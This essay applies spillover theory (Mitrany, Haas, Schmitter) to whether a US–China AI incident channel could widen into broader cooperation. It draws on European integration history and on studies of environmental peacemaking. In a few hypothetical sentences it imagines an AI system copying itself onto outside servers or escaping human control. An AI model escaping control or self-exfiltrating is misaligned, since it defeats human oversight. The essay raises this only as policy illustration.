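# Spillover from Technical Cooperation to Political Agreement: AI Risk Cooperation with Authoritarian States

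## What is spillover, and what would it mean for an AI risk agreement?

Spillover is the process by which cooperation on one task creates pressure for cooperation on others. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly to explain how six West European countries went from a common market in coal and steel to one for the whole economy. The idea may now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which the White House and China's State Council announced in nearly the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Could these modest steps lead to something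 larger, such as joint safety tests, limits on the most dangerous systems, or a less hostile relationship overall?

Anyone who expects so is relying, knowingly or not, on an argument that is more than eighty years old.

### Mitrany: begin with the task

Functionalism is the theory that peace grows from international bodies built around practical tasks rather than from political treaties. The political scientist David Mitrany set it out in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Many people at the time thought the remedy for war was federation, in which states would hand power to a common government under a common constitution. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim 2013) explains that Mitrany thought a federation would repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale.

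P. G. Bock sets out the argument in his part of the encyclopedia article *International Integration*, by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues. Wars come from poverty and other social and economic failures. States deal badly with these failures because each state governs one territory, while the problems cross borders. But governments can separate technical activities from political ones and give the technical ones to international agencies while their political disputes continue. Each agency's form then depends on its task. A body that manages a river, for example, needs only the countries along the river and some engineers, and it deals only with the river.

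An arrangement that works in one field then becomes a model for others. The experts who run it, and in time the public, come to feel some loyalty to it as well as to their own state. The agencies multiply and start to coordinate because their tasks are connected. Mitrany allowed for a general political authority at the very end, though he left it vague and was in no hurry for it. He said the whole development would "make frontiers meaningless", but on Rosenboim's reading he expected states to stay sovereign and powerful, with a network of agencies supplementing them where they do badly.

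Mitrany did not make democracy a condition of membership. He wanted practical needs to replace ideology, and he argued against a union of democracies, which the American journalist Clarence Streit was then promoting. He thought such a union assumed far more agreement about democracy than existed and could break up as soon as one member changed its constitution. Europe in the 1930s had shown that a democratic constitution does not keep out anti-democratic movements. An agency for AI incidents that included both the United States and China would therefore be very much the kind of body he had in mind.

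Whether cooperation on AI risk would work as Mitrany hoped depends heavily on whether technical activities can be separated from political ones. When a state tells a rival that one of its AI systems has broken into a foreign computer network, it shares technical information, but it also admits what its systems can do. Mitrany's argument works only if engineers on both sides can treat such a report as technical information.

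### Haas: who does the pushing?

Mitrany said little about who would carry cooperation from one field to the next. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, offered an answer in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. His revision is called neofunctionalism, although Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, call the label partly a case of "mistaken identity" because Haas had moved so far from Mitrany's functionalism. Mitrany thought that an agency's task determines its form and functions. Haas thought that joint institutions seek more power for themselves, and that organised interests such as business associations and trade unions push in the same direction. Mitrany also cared about changes in popular support, whereas Haas focused on elites and assumed that the public would go along. Haas also limited his theory to regions, while Mitrany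 had set no territorial limit.

Haas wanted to explain integration, which he defined as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre whose institutions have or demand authority over the existing states. Spillover drives that process. In the encyclopedia article, he defined spillover as "the accretion of new powers and tasks to a central institutional structure" in response to changing demands from interest groups, parties and bureaucracies. It starts in one field, at first separate from other political concerns, and expands into related fields once the main actors see that they cannot otherwise achieve their original aims.

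Under this definition, the actors need not want a wider union or even share the same aims. Each only tries to get the most out of the first arrangement. The definition also allows for failure. In 1958 Haas thought spillover was more or less automatic, but he had abandoned that view by the time of the encyclopedia article. Actors who discover that they depend on a joint institution more than they intended may accept this and build on it, or they may decide that their original aims were a mistake and retreat. Haas saw little reason to think retreat was less likely.

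Later writers sorted the pressures into three types, and the European case shows all of them. In 1952 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany opened a common market in coal and steel, removing trade barriers in both goods and adopting common policies on competition, subsidies, cartels and investment. By 1958 the same six had set up the European Economic Community, a general common market, and Euratom, a joint body for atomic energy.

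Functional spillover happens because one sector depends on another. Coal and steel have to be transported, so a common market in them works badly unless transport policy is integrated too. Similarly, Haas attributed the creation of Euratom partly to the Coal and Steel Community's failure to resolve a major European fuel crisis.

Political spillover comes from national elites changing their minds about where their interests lie. Industrialists, dealers and unions in coal and steel wanted the same rules to cover neighbouring sectors, and they formed cross-border associations to press for this. Socialist parties saw a chance to enact welfare programmes that had stalled at home, and free-traders saw a chance to open markets. Civil servants who had committed to one set of joint measures found they needed others to make the first set work.

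Cultivated spillover is the work of the joint institution's own staff, in this case at the High Authority, the Community's executive, and later at the European Commission. Governments bargaining alone tend to settle on whatever the most reluctant of them will accept. High Authority officials could instead arrange for governments to trade concessions in related fields, so that each felt it had gained something. These bargains usually expanded an institution's mandate.

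Haas built the theory from this case, so his own account of it cannot also serve as a test of the theory. Looking back over fifty years in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002), his student Philippe Schmitter conceded that the dependence between sectors took longer to have an effect than the theorists had expected, that interest groups found it harder to organise across borders, and that the Commission played its activist role only occasionally.

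Functional spillover, one of the three pressures, seems plausible in the case of AI. If Chinese officials were warned that an American system had copied itself onto outside servers, they would need to know how capable it was in order to act on the warning. For that, the two sides would need a common way of testing systems, which goes well beyond incident reports. Political spillover would need companies or ministries in both countries that want common rules and are free to lobby for them. Cultivated spillover would need a joint staff, which neither government mentioned in the one sentence it used to announce the channel.

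### Schmitter's grid of outcomes

When European integration stalled in the mid-1960s, Schmitter replaced Haas's single expected path with a range of outcomes. These differ in scope, meaning the subjects that the parties handle jointly, and in level, meaning the authority of their joint bodies. Scope and level can change independently. Stumpf (2010), in *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, describes the seven outcomes in his 1971 version.

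The AI incident channel can serve as a worked example if it starts with some joint authority that can grow or shrink. The example therefore uses two invented rules: the two governments must report serious incidents within a day, and a small joint panel of technical officers decides which incidents count as serious.

| Outcome | Scope | Level | What happens to the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Up | Up | The governments add the testing of new AI systems, and the panel may order tests |
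| Spill-around | Up | Same | New talks open on biological misuse and on theft of AI systems, but the panel gets no new powers |
| Build-up | Same | Up | The channel still covers only incidents, but the panel may now demand technical records and rule on causes |
| Retrenchment | Down | Up | The governments drop cyberattacks as too sensitive, and give the panel binding powers over the incidents that remain |
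| Muddle-about | Up | Down | The panel discusses more and more kinds of risk, while its decisions become mere advice |
| Spill-back | Down | Down | One government stops reporting military incidents and ignores the panel's rulings on the rest |
| Encapsulation | Same | Same | The channel goes on working, and officials now and then revise the reporting form |

In his later writing, Schmitter used "muddle-about" for parties that carry on without changing their institutions, which is hard to tell from encapsulation; the table keeps the older sense. "Spillover" is also narrower here than in ordinary use, because it requires scope and level to rise together. A series of new US–China working groups that each had to refer every decision home would be spill-around, though newspapers would very likely call it spillover.

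Schmitter expected encapsulation, in which the parties find an arrangement that meets their minimal common aims and then seal it off from its surroundings. The people it serves grow content with it and do not want to risk it for uncertain gains, and the officials who run it become attached to their procedures. He thought that hundreds if not thousands of international bodies were like this, doing useful work without changing their member states.

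His reasoning implies that a channel that works well will probably stay as it is, because parties satisfied with what they get have no reason to change it. Governments add subjects or powers when they are moderately dissatisfied, and pull out when they are strongly dissatisfied. If that is right, wider cooperation has to start from partial failure, and between rivals there may be little difference between a failure that widens cooperation and one that ends it.

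Schmitter also thought spill-around was easy, because there are usually plenty of uncontroversial subjects to take up. He argued that states lose least from spill-back at the beginning, when they have invested little. He considered full spillover unlikely in the early rounds, if only because mistrust makes negotiators cautious. He was describing neighbouring states that had set out to integrate. The United States and China have not, so his grid is safer to use here for naming outcomes than for predicting them.

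### Widening, deeper institutions and value convergence

People who hope for spillover from AI talks often hope for several things at once. One is widening, where an agreement comes to cover more subjects. Another is deeper institutions, where joint bodies gain authority (a rise in level on Schmitter's grid). A third, different in kind, is value convergence, where the parties' political values become more alike.

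Value convergence does not appear on the grid. Schmitter was explicit that the theory is about the strategies political actors adopt, not about "peoples growing to like each other more and more". Haas likewise thought that cooperation could spread without deep consensus. Mitrany comes closest, because he hoped that loyalties would shift, but loyalty to an agency is much less than agreement about politics. A Chinese regulator might come to trust American incident reports completely and still believe that multi-party elections would ruin China.

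The six founding members of the European Coal and Steel Community were all democracies when they began, as Schmitter notes of the region. Their path to the common market is therefore evidence about how similar states extend cooperation to new subjects and strengthen their institutions, not evidence that cooperation changes the values of an authoritarian partner.

The hopes also diverge in practice. Two governments could add biological misuse, then model theft, then military accidents to their AI agenda while their politics drifted further apart. Someone concerned about catastrophe would consider that a large success, while someone who wanted the talks to liberalise China would have to consider it a failure.

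### Spillover and linkage

An agreement can also widen through linkage, a deliberate bargain that ties one subject to another. Haas and colleagues describe a clear case from the United Nations during the Cold War, which they call "balancing". African and Asian governments supported the superpowers on Cold War security questions in return for superpower support on colonial, social and economic ones. Cooperation on either subject could have worked without the other, but the parties linked them because each had something the other wanted.

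It would be linkage if the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports and China agreed in return to joint testing of AI systems, and spillover if the two countries began joint testing because they could not understand each other's incident reports without it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the concessions that governments exchanged with the High Authority's help were also bargains, and cultivated spillover is partly linkage with a broker. A workable test is whether the first task would have kept working if the governments had never added the second.

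The difference between spillover and linkage affects how long the wider agreement is likely to last. After spillover, each side has its own reason to keep the added task, because the original task suffers without it. Under linkage, a side has that reason only while it gets something in return. A government can also use the linkage to apply pressure, for example by withholding incident reports until the other side makes concessions on tariffs.

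### Three predictions and the evidence for each

There are three competing predictions for an AI risk agreement between a democracy and an authoritarian state: cooperation will widen, it will stay narrow, or the states' broader rivalry will capture it. Capture means that the rivalry determines whether the agreement continues, what it covers or whom it serves.

A longer list of subjects is not enough to confirm that spillover has occurred. Schmitter proposed a test that could count against his own theory. If a joint body takes on a new role without earlier strain in its work, the needs of the task did not cause the change. A subject that two presidents add at a friendly summit may show only that relations have improved. The evidence for spillover would be much stronger if officials had complained that the channel could not do its job without the new subject, and stronger still if the governments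 added it while relations were getting worse.

A channel that survives disputes, gets regular use and changes only in small ways supports the prediction that cooperation stays narrow. But a channel may also stay narrow because nobody has yet had a reason to extend it. Better evidence comes from cases where users met an obvious obstacle, knew which further agreement would remove it, and carried on without that agreement. Schmitter accepted that if strains appear and nobody even looks for a remedy, the basic functionalist assumption is false.

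Capture is easiest to see when a government suspends the channel over something unrelated to AI, such as an arms sale or a tariff. Less visibly, a government might drop the subjects on which it holds a lead, or use the incident reports mainly to learn about its rival's systems. It might even propose new subjects to slow the rival down, which outsiders could not distinguish from widening without knowing who proposed them and whose work they hamper.

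An unused channel is the hardest case to interpret. There may have been no serious incidents, or each government may have had incidents and chosen not to reveal them. These explanations lead to different predictions, and an outsider may be unable to tell which is right until an incident happens that neither side can hide.

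## What conditions does spillover need, and do they hold with authoritarian states?

Haas tried to state in advance which agreements are more likely to widen. His conditions, published in 1968 in his part of the encyclopedia article by Haas and colleagues, concern the task, the people in charge on each side and how similar the regimes are. He based them on a comparison of regional organisations around the world, many of them only a few years old, so they are closer to informed generalisations than to tested laws. They are still the best place to start, because Haas asked directly whether authoritarian governments could take part.

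### Which tasks expand

Haas thought that some tasks naturally expand and others are easy to confine. The ideal task for spillover closely affects economic welfare and starts from very specific requirements that the parties still cannot meet without granting new powers. Examples include a common market for a few named products and a plan to remove import quotas by fixed percentages over fixed periods. Uniform road signs are just as specific but too trivial, because once governments have agreed on the signs, no industry or trade union has a reason to demand anything further.

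According to Niemann and Schmitter, even when two fields are strongly linked, officials must find the pressure to act on the link compelling, and they are more likely to do so when they care a great deal about the original goal. The European single market, for example, included free movement of people. A government that stops checking travellers at its borders with other members needs some assurance about who is entering at the outer borders. Governments that wanted the market to work therefore took up visas, asylum, immigration and police cooperation together.

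Haas judged that joint work on defence and armaments spilled over less than common markets did. NATO's chief architects had not planned in 1948 to integrate the members' forces, and the members, though allies, did so only in response to their weakness during the Korean War. After 1953 they integrated further mainly where acting jointly would save a lot of money, and in the early 1960s disagreements over nuclear weapons began to divide them.

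### Who has to be in charge

Haas allowed that the leaders' wish to work together might be "purely tactical". But their objectives must be parallel or converge, each side must expect rewards compatible with those the other expects, and they must share enough values to take part in a joint institution. Partners of very unequal power or wealth rarely meet these conditions.

Haas also required the elites to be open. An open elite recruits from large parts of society, works through a rational bureaucracy and avoids firm ideological commitments. Its members can take posts in an international body and commit their followers to its decisions without feeling that they have betrayed those followers or their own beliefs. Members of a closed elite probably cannot do this. "Totalitarian elites do not qualify", Haas wrote, and neither do the oligarchical cliques of traditional societies.

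He wrote that formal democracy "need not prevail", but that rulers must tolerate dissident groups and want to placate them. His account relies on industrialists and unions demanding that a joint body take on more responsibilities, and they must be free to make such demands. Börzel and Risse (2019), in *Grand Theories of Integration and the Challenges of Comparative Regionalism*, make the same point about European integration theories in general. Domestic groups are unlikely to form and campaign for regional institutions under an authoritarian government that controls the economy.

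Haas thought, however, that other political systems might contain "functional equivalents" of pluralism, according to *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005). In China, rival ministries or large state-linked companies might play this part. A ministry responsible for industrial safety, for example, could argue for common tests because they would make its own job easier. But it could do so only as long as the party leadership allowed it, whereas a European steel association did not need anyone's permission.

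### Authoritarian rule and difference between regimes

After ruling out totalitarian elites, Haas made an exception for regions where all the elites are totalitarian. He thought that such elites, if they had a "sharp common purpose", were as well equipped to integrate a region as uniformly democratic ones. He had in mind the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. After the Hungarian revolution of 1956, its members took up joint planning, with each country specialising in certain products, and Haas believed that an integrated communist Europe was taking shape.

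These two claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a common ideology can stand in for open elites, because leaders who already share a goal do not need interest groups to push them toward it. The example is also weaker than Haas made it sound. Elsewhere in the article he listed the same council among organisations that rarely work harmoniously, because their members differ so much in power and development, and the council dissolved in 1991.

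If Haas was even roughly right, though, the obstacle between Washington and Beijing is partly authoritarian rule and partly the difference between their regimes. He expected groups of states with different kinds of regime to stress sovereignty, equality and non-intervention, and to agree on little beyond keeping things as they are. One of his examples was the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which had members from both Cold War blocs and struggled to make common policy on anything but trivial matters.

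More recent evidence shows, however, that a mixture of regimes does not prevent states from creating joint authority, at least on paper. Börzel and Risse compared regional organisations by how much authority their members had pooled through majority voting or delegated to bodies such as courts. The African Union and several African, Andean and Caribbean communities ranked among the highest in the world in 2010, although their members trade little with one another and, in several of them, have different kinds of government. These governments seem to have created joint authority because they wanted to contain refugees and rebels from neighbouring wars, keep regimes stable, and attract aid and investment.

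The same comparison is discouraging about China's own region. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan trade heavily with each other but have no proper formal institutions of their own to manage that trade. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which China and Russia both belong, was in the group with the least joint authority. On a neofunctionalist view, decades of growing economic dependence in East Asia should have produced stronger regional institutions.

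### Two ways of learning from a surprise

Haas thought that governments that discover they have unintentionally strengthened a joint body could learn either to embrace the result or to retreat from it. In the encyclopedia article he wrote with colleagues, he described the tendencies behind spillover as adaptations "of extreme fragility" that had reversed in many well-known cases.

In Haas's account, governments retreat after spillover surprises them. But a government that knows the history of the European Community can anticipate spillover. Suppose American officials receive a Chinese incident report and ask for test records to interpret it. If Beijing expects that request, it can insist from the start on an agreement that requires neither side to provide anything beyond the report itself. The Chinese leadership has more reason than most to think ahead about where cooperation might lead,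 because it has long suspected that foreigners use contact to undermine its rule.

Low visibility also helped spillover in Europe. According to Ruggie and colleagues, the strategy depended on discreet officials and little-known interest representatives, and it became much harder to use once parties and voters noticed the decisions being made in Brussels. Even then, Schmitter argues, member governments resisted the growth of joint tasks as much as they could. AI talks between the United States and China will not have the advantage of public indifference.

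### What Western Europe already had

When researchers applied neofunctionalism to Latin America and Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, they noticed conditions they had taken for granted in Europe. Schmitter lists these conditions. All the member states were democracies, and their citizens were free to organise within and across borders. NATO handled the region's external security, so the Community did not have to. The benefits of integration were spread widely and shifted over time, and differences in size, wealth and products cut across each other, which made it less likely that the same country would lose every time.

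Schmitter also mentions that the members trusted each other not to use or threaten force to get their way. This condition may matter most between rivals. Because of that trust, the members worried less about who was gaining more. France could accept a deal that helped West Germany somewhat more than itself because it did not expect West Germany to attack. Without such trust, a government may reject a deal that would benefit both sides, for fear that the other will turn its larger share into military strength.

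### Can technical work stay technical?

Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisations, wrote the best-known critique of Mitrany's functionalism in the 1950s. P. G. Bock reports it in Haas and colleagues and tries to answer it. Claude rejected the premise that poverty and social failure cause war, arguing that war might well cause them instead. He also denied that governments can separate technical matters from political ones. Even if they could, he thought, they would insist on settling their political quarrels before turning to welfare.

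Bock conceded that every international activity has political implications and that governments will step in once they feel them. But he thought an activity could still develop with some independence as long as governments regarded it as mainly technical, or as unimportant to their larger concerns. This argument is reasonable for the international postal service but much weaker for AI, which neither Washington nor Beijing regards as unimportant.

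Wolfram Hanreider, a sympathetic writer, raised a further difficulty in his part of the same article. He wrote that the specialised work of bodies such as the Universal Postal Union and the International Labour Organisation gave them some independence from politics, and for that reason did not lend itself to much spillover into controversial areas. If so, the people who design an agreement between rivals must either make it technical enough to survive, in which case it will probably stay narrow, or leave it room to expand and expose it to the rivalry.

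Claude also doubted that habits of cooperation carry over from one field to another. He expected technical cooperation to grow until a political crisis halted it, and he pointed out that war kept interrupting the projects that were supposed to end it. According to Bock, several of the international unions founded in the nineteenth century for communications and transport survived both world wars and were still working in the 1960s, which partly answers Claude. This is an impressive record of durability but very weak evidence that cooperation spreads, since the unions' members fought each other in both wars.

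Neither side won the argument about loyalty. Claude saw no reason why new institutions should create new loyalties, and Bock replied that hardly anyone had studied the officials involved.

Claude's last objection was that Mitrany's programme would take a long time, which the world might not have. Bock had no real answer, only the general complaint that Claude's evidence was not much better than the functionalists'. The objection has grown stronger with AI, where six years is a very long time. The six European states took about that long to get from coal and steel to a general common market, even under nearly ideal conditions.

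### High politics and the empty chair

Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, raised a different objection. He accepted that states could integrate in "low politics", meaning economic and social coordination, but thought this would have little or no effect on "high politics", the matters of security and national standing over which states guard their sovereignty. Ruggie (2008) describes the long debate between Hoffmann and Haas on this point in *Beyond the nation state*, an introduction written with three colleagues for a reissue of Haas's 1964 book. Haas denied that the line between low and high politics was clear, and predicted that integration could cross it in Europe.

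In a footnote in *The Study of Regional Integration*, Haas (1970) put "high politics" on a list of "mythical animals" that scholars should stop talking about. In another footnote, he took up the suggestion that a subject's importance lies in the attitudes of politicians, who can change their minds about it. This is a good reply to the view that certain subjects are permanently off limits. But politicians can also come to treat a subject that engineers have handled quietly for years as a matter of national security.

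Events in the Community seemed to favour Hoffmann. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, ordered his ministers to stay away from meetings of its Council, and this "empty chair" crisis effectively paralysed the Community into 1966. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he halted the steady growth of the Commission's powers and a planned move to majority voting. He had seen where integration was heading and stopped it, which is the second kind of learning in Haas's scheme. He also made a full-scale effort to turn the Community into an instrument of French foreign policy. This was an attempt at capture by the elected leader of a democracy in a dispute among allies.

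Haas lost faith in his theory and called it obsolescent in 1971 and again in 1975. Other scholars accepted his judgment. Of the ten contributors to a major 1971 volume on regional integration, only one was still writing about the subject ten years later. Economic growth had slowed across Western Europe by then, and critics concluded that spillover depended on good economic conditions.

Integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, when the member states signed and easily ratified the Single European Act. The act revived the project of a single market, and interest in neofunctionalism returned with it. In 1991 the member states agreed at Maastricht to create a common currency, which governments had rejected several times as too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. Haas withdrew part of his verdict in his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*. Niemann and Schmitter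 report that he thought revised versions of the theory, which had dropped the claim that spillover is automatic, had "a new lease on life" and were "no longer obsolescent".

Niemann and Schmitter answer Hoffmann by pointing out that neither de Gaulle nor Margaret Thatcher prevented the Community from taking on more tasks in the long run. They are right about Europe, but the Community could recover because its Commission, court and common market still existed when governments became interested again. An incident channel with no staff of its own would leave much less to revive after twenty bad years. Europe's recovery also depended on more than technical pressure. Ruggie and colleagues think German reunification, and the wish to bind Germany firmly to its neighbours, played a major part in the Maastricht agreement.

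### A global body with communist members

Haas tested his ideas outside Europe, on an organisation that both communist and capitalist states had joined. In his 1964 book *Beyond the Nation-State*, he studied the International Labour Organisation (ILO), which drafts international conventions on working conditions. He chose it partly for its long history and partly because its subject, workers' rights, was close to the social forces behind European integration. The ILO also gives seats to employers and trade unions alongside governments. If organised interests drive spillover, spillover should have been more likely there than in most global bodies.

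Haas coded more than forty years of labour conventions and, according to Ruggie and colleagues, found few of the consequences that his theory predicted. The International Labour Organization had produced a substantial body of labour law and helped build a network of non-governmental organisations around it, but the politics of its member governments still constrained it. Ruggie explains that its leaders had little room for initiative because governments, employers and workers lacked a common set of interests or ideas. They could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services".

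The communist members posed a problem that technical goodwill could not remove, because the ILO's founders had assumed that employers exist separately from governments. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, other delegates asked how a country in which the state owned all the enterprises could send an employer. *Soviet Employers in the ILO* reports that hardly any other debate in the organisation's history was as furious. An AI safety body that reserved seats for companies or independent scientists could run into the same trouble, since American delegates would ask whom the Chinese members really represented.

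Communist membership cannot explain the whole result. The Soviet Union was absent for most of the ILO's first thirty-five years, and the organisation did not outgrow national politics then either. Most of the international cooperation Haas later examined was also encapsulated and taught the participants little. UN peacekeeping, which is closer to national security, decayed.

### Checking an AI incident agreement

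Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other promptly about serious AI incidents. The table compares this agreement with Haas and Schmitter's conditions.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task is specific | Met, if the text defines an incident | Officials can list the events that they must report |
| The task is economically important | Mostly fails | It prevents losses and creates no new income, so few firms or workers would campaign to extend it |
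| The parties cannot complete the task without new powers | Unclear | Passing on a warning takes only a line of communication; acting on one may take joint testing |
| The task lies outside defence | Fails in part | A report about an accident also reveals what a country's systems can do |
| Expectations are compatible | Unclear | Both governments want to avoid a disaster, and each also wants to stay ahead |
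| The partners are of similar power | Roughly met | They are the two leading AI powers |
| Elites are open | Fails in China | The Communist Party recruits widely and values technical training, but it has an official ideology and suppresses organised dissent |
| Regimes are alike | Fails | One is a democracy and the other a one-party state |
| Citizens can organise across borders | Fails | Chinese companies and scientists cannot form a lobby with foreigners against the party's wishes |
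| Another body handles security | Fails | Each country is the other's main military concern, and no organisation stands above them both |

These failures make political spillover the least likely kind, because without open elites and the freedom to organise, hardly anyone in China could press for wider cooperation from below. Functional spillover is more robust because it needs only two governments that find the existing arrangement inadequate. It could still happen if officials on both sides kept receiving warnings they could not use. They would then have to decide whether better warnings were worth the secrets they would reveal.

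Haas did allow one exception for groups of unlike states. He wrote that "only a sudden realization of common danger" was likely to move them beyond minimal cooperation. Members of the Organization of American States, for example, agreed on joint action only when one member posed an obvious military danger to the rest. An AI system that had escaped human control might alarm the US and Chinese governments in the same way. However, the system would probably have come from a laboratory in one of the two countries, and the other country's government might see an attack, or at best negligence, rather than a common emergency. A prompt and believable report through the incident channel could make some difference to which view prevailed.

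If cooperation widened after such a scare, habits formed in technical work would have had little to do with it. The wider cooperation might not last, either. Haas noted that earlier writers on leagues and alliances had usually concluded that military danger brought states together and that they drifted apart once it had passed.

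## What do studies of many rival states find?

Haas compared a limited number of organisations and judged each himself. Political scientists have since assembled data on thousands of pairs of states, many of them enemies, which lets them test whether pairs that cooperate on something practical later have better relations than pairs that do not. None of this research is about AI, and most of it tests something looser than spillover as Haas defined it, usually whether relations improve or whether governments vote more alike at the United Nations.

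### Environmental agreements between rivals

The closest test comes from research on "environmental peacemaking", the idea that enemies who jointly manage a shared river or forest may become less hostile. The idea draws heavily on functionalism. In *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, Ide (2018) examined whether rival states that had signed an environmental agreement were more likely to reconcile afterwards. He counted only agreements on water or nature conservation that committed a few states, usually no more than four, to actual exchange and cooperation.

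In *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, Ide describes a three-part study that began with a statistical analysis of 3,164 "dyad-years" between 1946 and 2010. A dyad-year is one pair of states in one year, so a twenty-year rivalry supplies twenty observations. The second part was a qualitative comparative analysis of 20 cases, a method that looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's effect separately. Ide then used six case studies to check and refine the results.

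Rivals that signed an environmental agreement were significantly more likely to reconcile within the next five years. But this depended on both states being stable at home, paying a lot of attention to the environment, having cooperated on it before, and having already begun to reconcile. Agreements had no effect where reconciliation had not begun, and even where they helped, they were not usually the main cause. If the same holds for AI, an incident channel could help Washington and Beijing reconcile once they had begun to, but could not start the process.

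Ide acknowledges two weaknesses in his study. First, treaties are an imperfect measure of cooperation, because governments may never carry out the provisions they sign and may cooperate informally without a treaty. Second, reconciliation between rivals is a modest outcome, closer to the absence of fighting than to friendship.

Ide and Detges (2018) tried to fix both problems in *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking*. For the years 1956 to 2006, they counted friendly dealings over water, from supportive statements to scientific exchange and economic help, between states that shared a river basin. They measured relations on a five-step scale that runs from severe rivalry through lesser rivalry, negative peace and warm peace to a security community. Pairs of states with more friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years were more likely to move up the scale.

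The link was considerably stronger for pairs that were not in acute conflict. Among pairs in intense conflict, it was positive but not statistically significant. In a later article for a general audience, *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*, Detges and Ide (2019) wrote that the effect does not apply to states with tense relations. This slightly overstates the result, which could mean either that there is no effect or that there were too few cases to detect a small one.

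Other changes seemed to matter more than water cooperation, including the end of the Cold War and the establishment of democracy in both states. An agreement with China cannot count on both states being democracies. Water is also a favourable case for the theory. Ide and Detges chose it partly because earlier researchers largely agreed that cooperation on water was more likely to improve relations than other environmental cooperation. Governments find it easier to cooperate on water than to settle a border, and AI is probably closer in difficulty to a border dispute.

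There is less evidence that cooperation widens than that relations improve. Ide (2018) reviewed the literature in *The impact of environmental cooperation on peacemaking* and concluded that environmental cooperation can bring about a "symbolic rapprochement" between states but is unlikely to lead to substantial integration. The water study gives somewhat more reason for hope, since it also found some movement at the friendlier end of the scale.

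The review also compared ways cooperation might improve relations. Trust and joint institutions had the most support. Growing interdependence, which is closest to Haas's functional spillover, had the least, and Ide reports that the review found no observed case of it. His own later case studies did find some. Turkey and Syria, for example, went from cooperating on flood prevention to planning shared hydroelectric projects. This spillover stayed within river management, and the Syrian civil war later ended the rapprochement.

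### Did the agreement cause the thaw?

States that already get on better are more likely to sign agreements. Researchers call this selection, and it can make a useless agreement look effective.

Suppose there are 200 pairs of rival states, 100 already warming to each other and 100 still hostile. 40% of the warming pairs and 10% of the hostile pairs will reconcile whether or not they sign an agreement, so agreements have no effect. But the warming pairs are much more willing to sign.

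| Invented group | Pairs | Pairs that later reconcile |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, already warming | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Signed, still hostile | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Did not sign, already warming | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Did not sign, still hostile | 80 | 8 (10%) |

Of the 100 pairs that signed, 34 reconcile, compared with 16 of the 100 that did not. A researcher who looked only at these totals would conclude that an agreement doubles the chance of reconciliation. The false effect disappears if the researcher compares warming pairs only with other warming pairs and hostile pairs only with other hostile pairs, but that requires knowing which pairs were warming before any agreement was signed.

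Ide finds that agreements work only where reconciliation has begun. This is consistent with agreements speeding up reconciliation, but also with a selection effect. Pairs of states that have begun to reconcile vary in how warm their relations are, and the warmest pairs may be the most likely both to sign agreements and to make peace. Detges and Ide accept that water cooperation may be a sign or a cause of improving relations and suppose that it is "a bit of both", but nobody has established how much of each.

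In the newest test, *Peace treaties' environmental provisions and conflict recurrence*, Böhmelt and Bakaki (2026) try to account for selection directly. They examined 1,258 peace agreements from 1990 to 2020, covering both civil wars and wars between states. Of these agreements, 115 contained a clause on the environment. In one of their models, the probability that fighting resumed was 6.7% after agreements without such a clause and 2.7% after agreements with one. They then estimated two equations together, one for which agreements contain a clause and one for which agreements fail, and allowed for unmeasured causes that affect both. The estimated reduction in the probability of renewed fighting then rose to about ten percentage points.

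An average fall of ten points is surprisingly large, because only 85 of the agreements, fewer than 7%, failed. It is possible only if the agreements with environmental clauses would otherwise have failed far more often than the rest. Böhmelt and Bakaki also use an agreement's length to predict whether it has a clause, but leave length out of the equation for renewed fighting. Longer agreements tend to settle more questions, and Böhmelt and Bakaki cite research showing that comprehensive agreements last longer. The estimated effect of the clause may therefore reflect the thoroughness of the whole agreement. They also measured what the parties wrote down, not whether anyone later cooperated, and their definition was broad enough to include epidemics and food security.

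### Do governments that meet more come to want the same things?

A second group of researchers has asked whether belonging to the same international organisations changes what governments want. Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, found that two states' interests grew more similar over time when they shared more memberships of "structured" organisations, meaning those that have developed institutional machinery of their own. Unstructured organisations had no such effect. The convergence was also weaker between states that were more unequal in power, which should be less of a problem for the United States and China than for most pairs.

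A great deal depends on how they measured interests. They used a score based on votes in the UN General Assembly, which compares two states' voting records and runs from −1 to 1:

score = 1 − 2 × (distance between the two records ÷ greatest possible distance)

Suppose two states take part in ten votes, and an abstention counts as one step from a yes and one step from a no. The states vote the same way on eight, differ by one step on another (a yes and an abstention), and oppose each other on the last (a yes and a no). The total distance is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 out of a possible 20, so the score is 1 − 2 × 3/20 = 0.7.

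Two governments can have a high voting-similarity score without sharing political values. *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (Bondanella 2009) reprints average scores for thirty countries, and in them Saudi Arabia and Zaire voted more like the United States than India did. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and Zaire was a dictatorship, while India was a democracy for nearly all of the period. The resolutions mostly concern foreign policy, so a government can agree with the United States about a war abroad while jailing its opponents at home.

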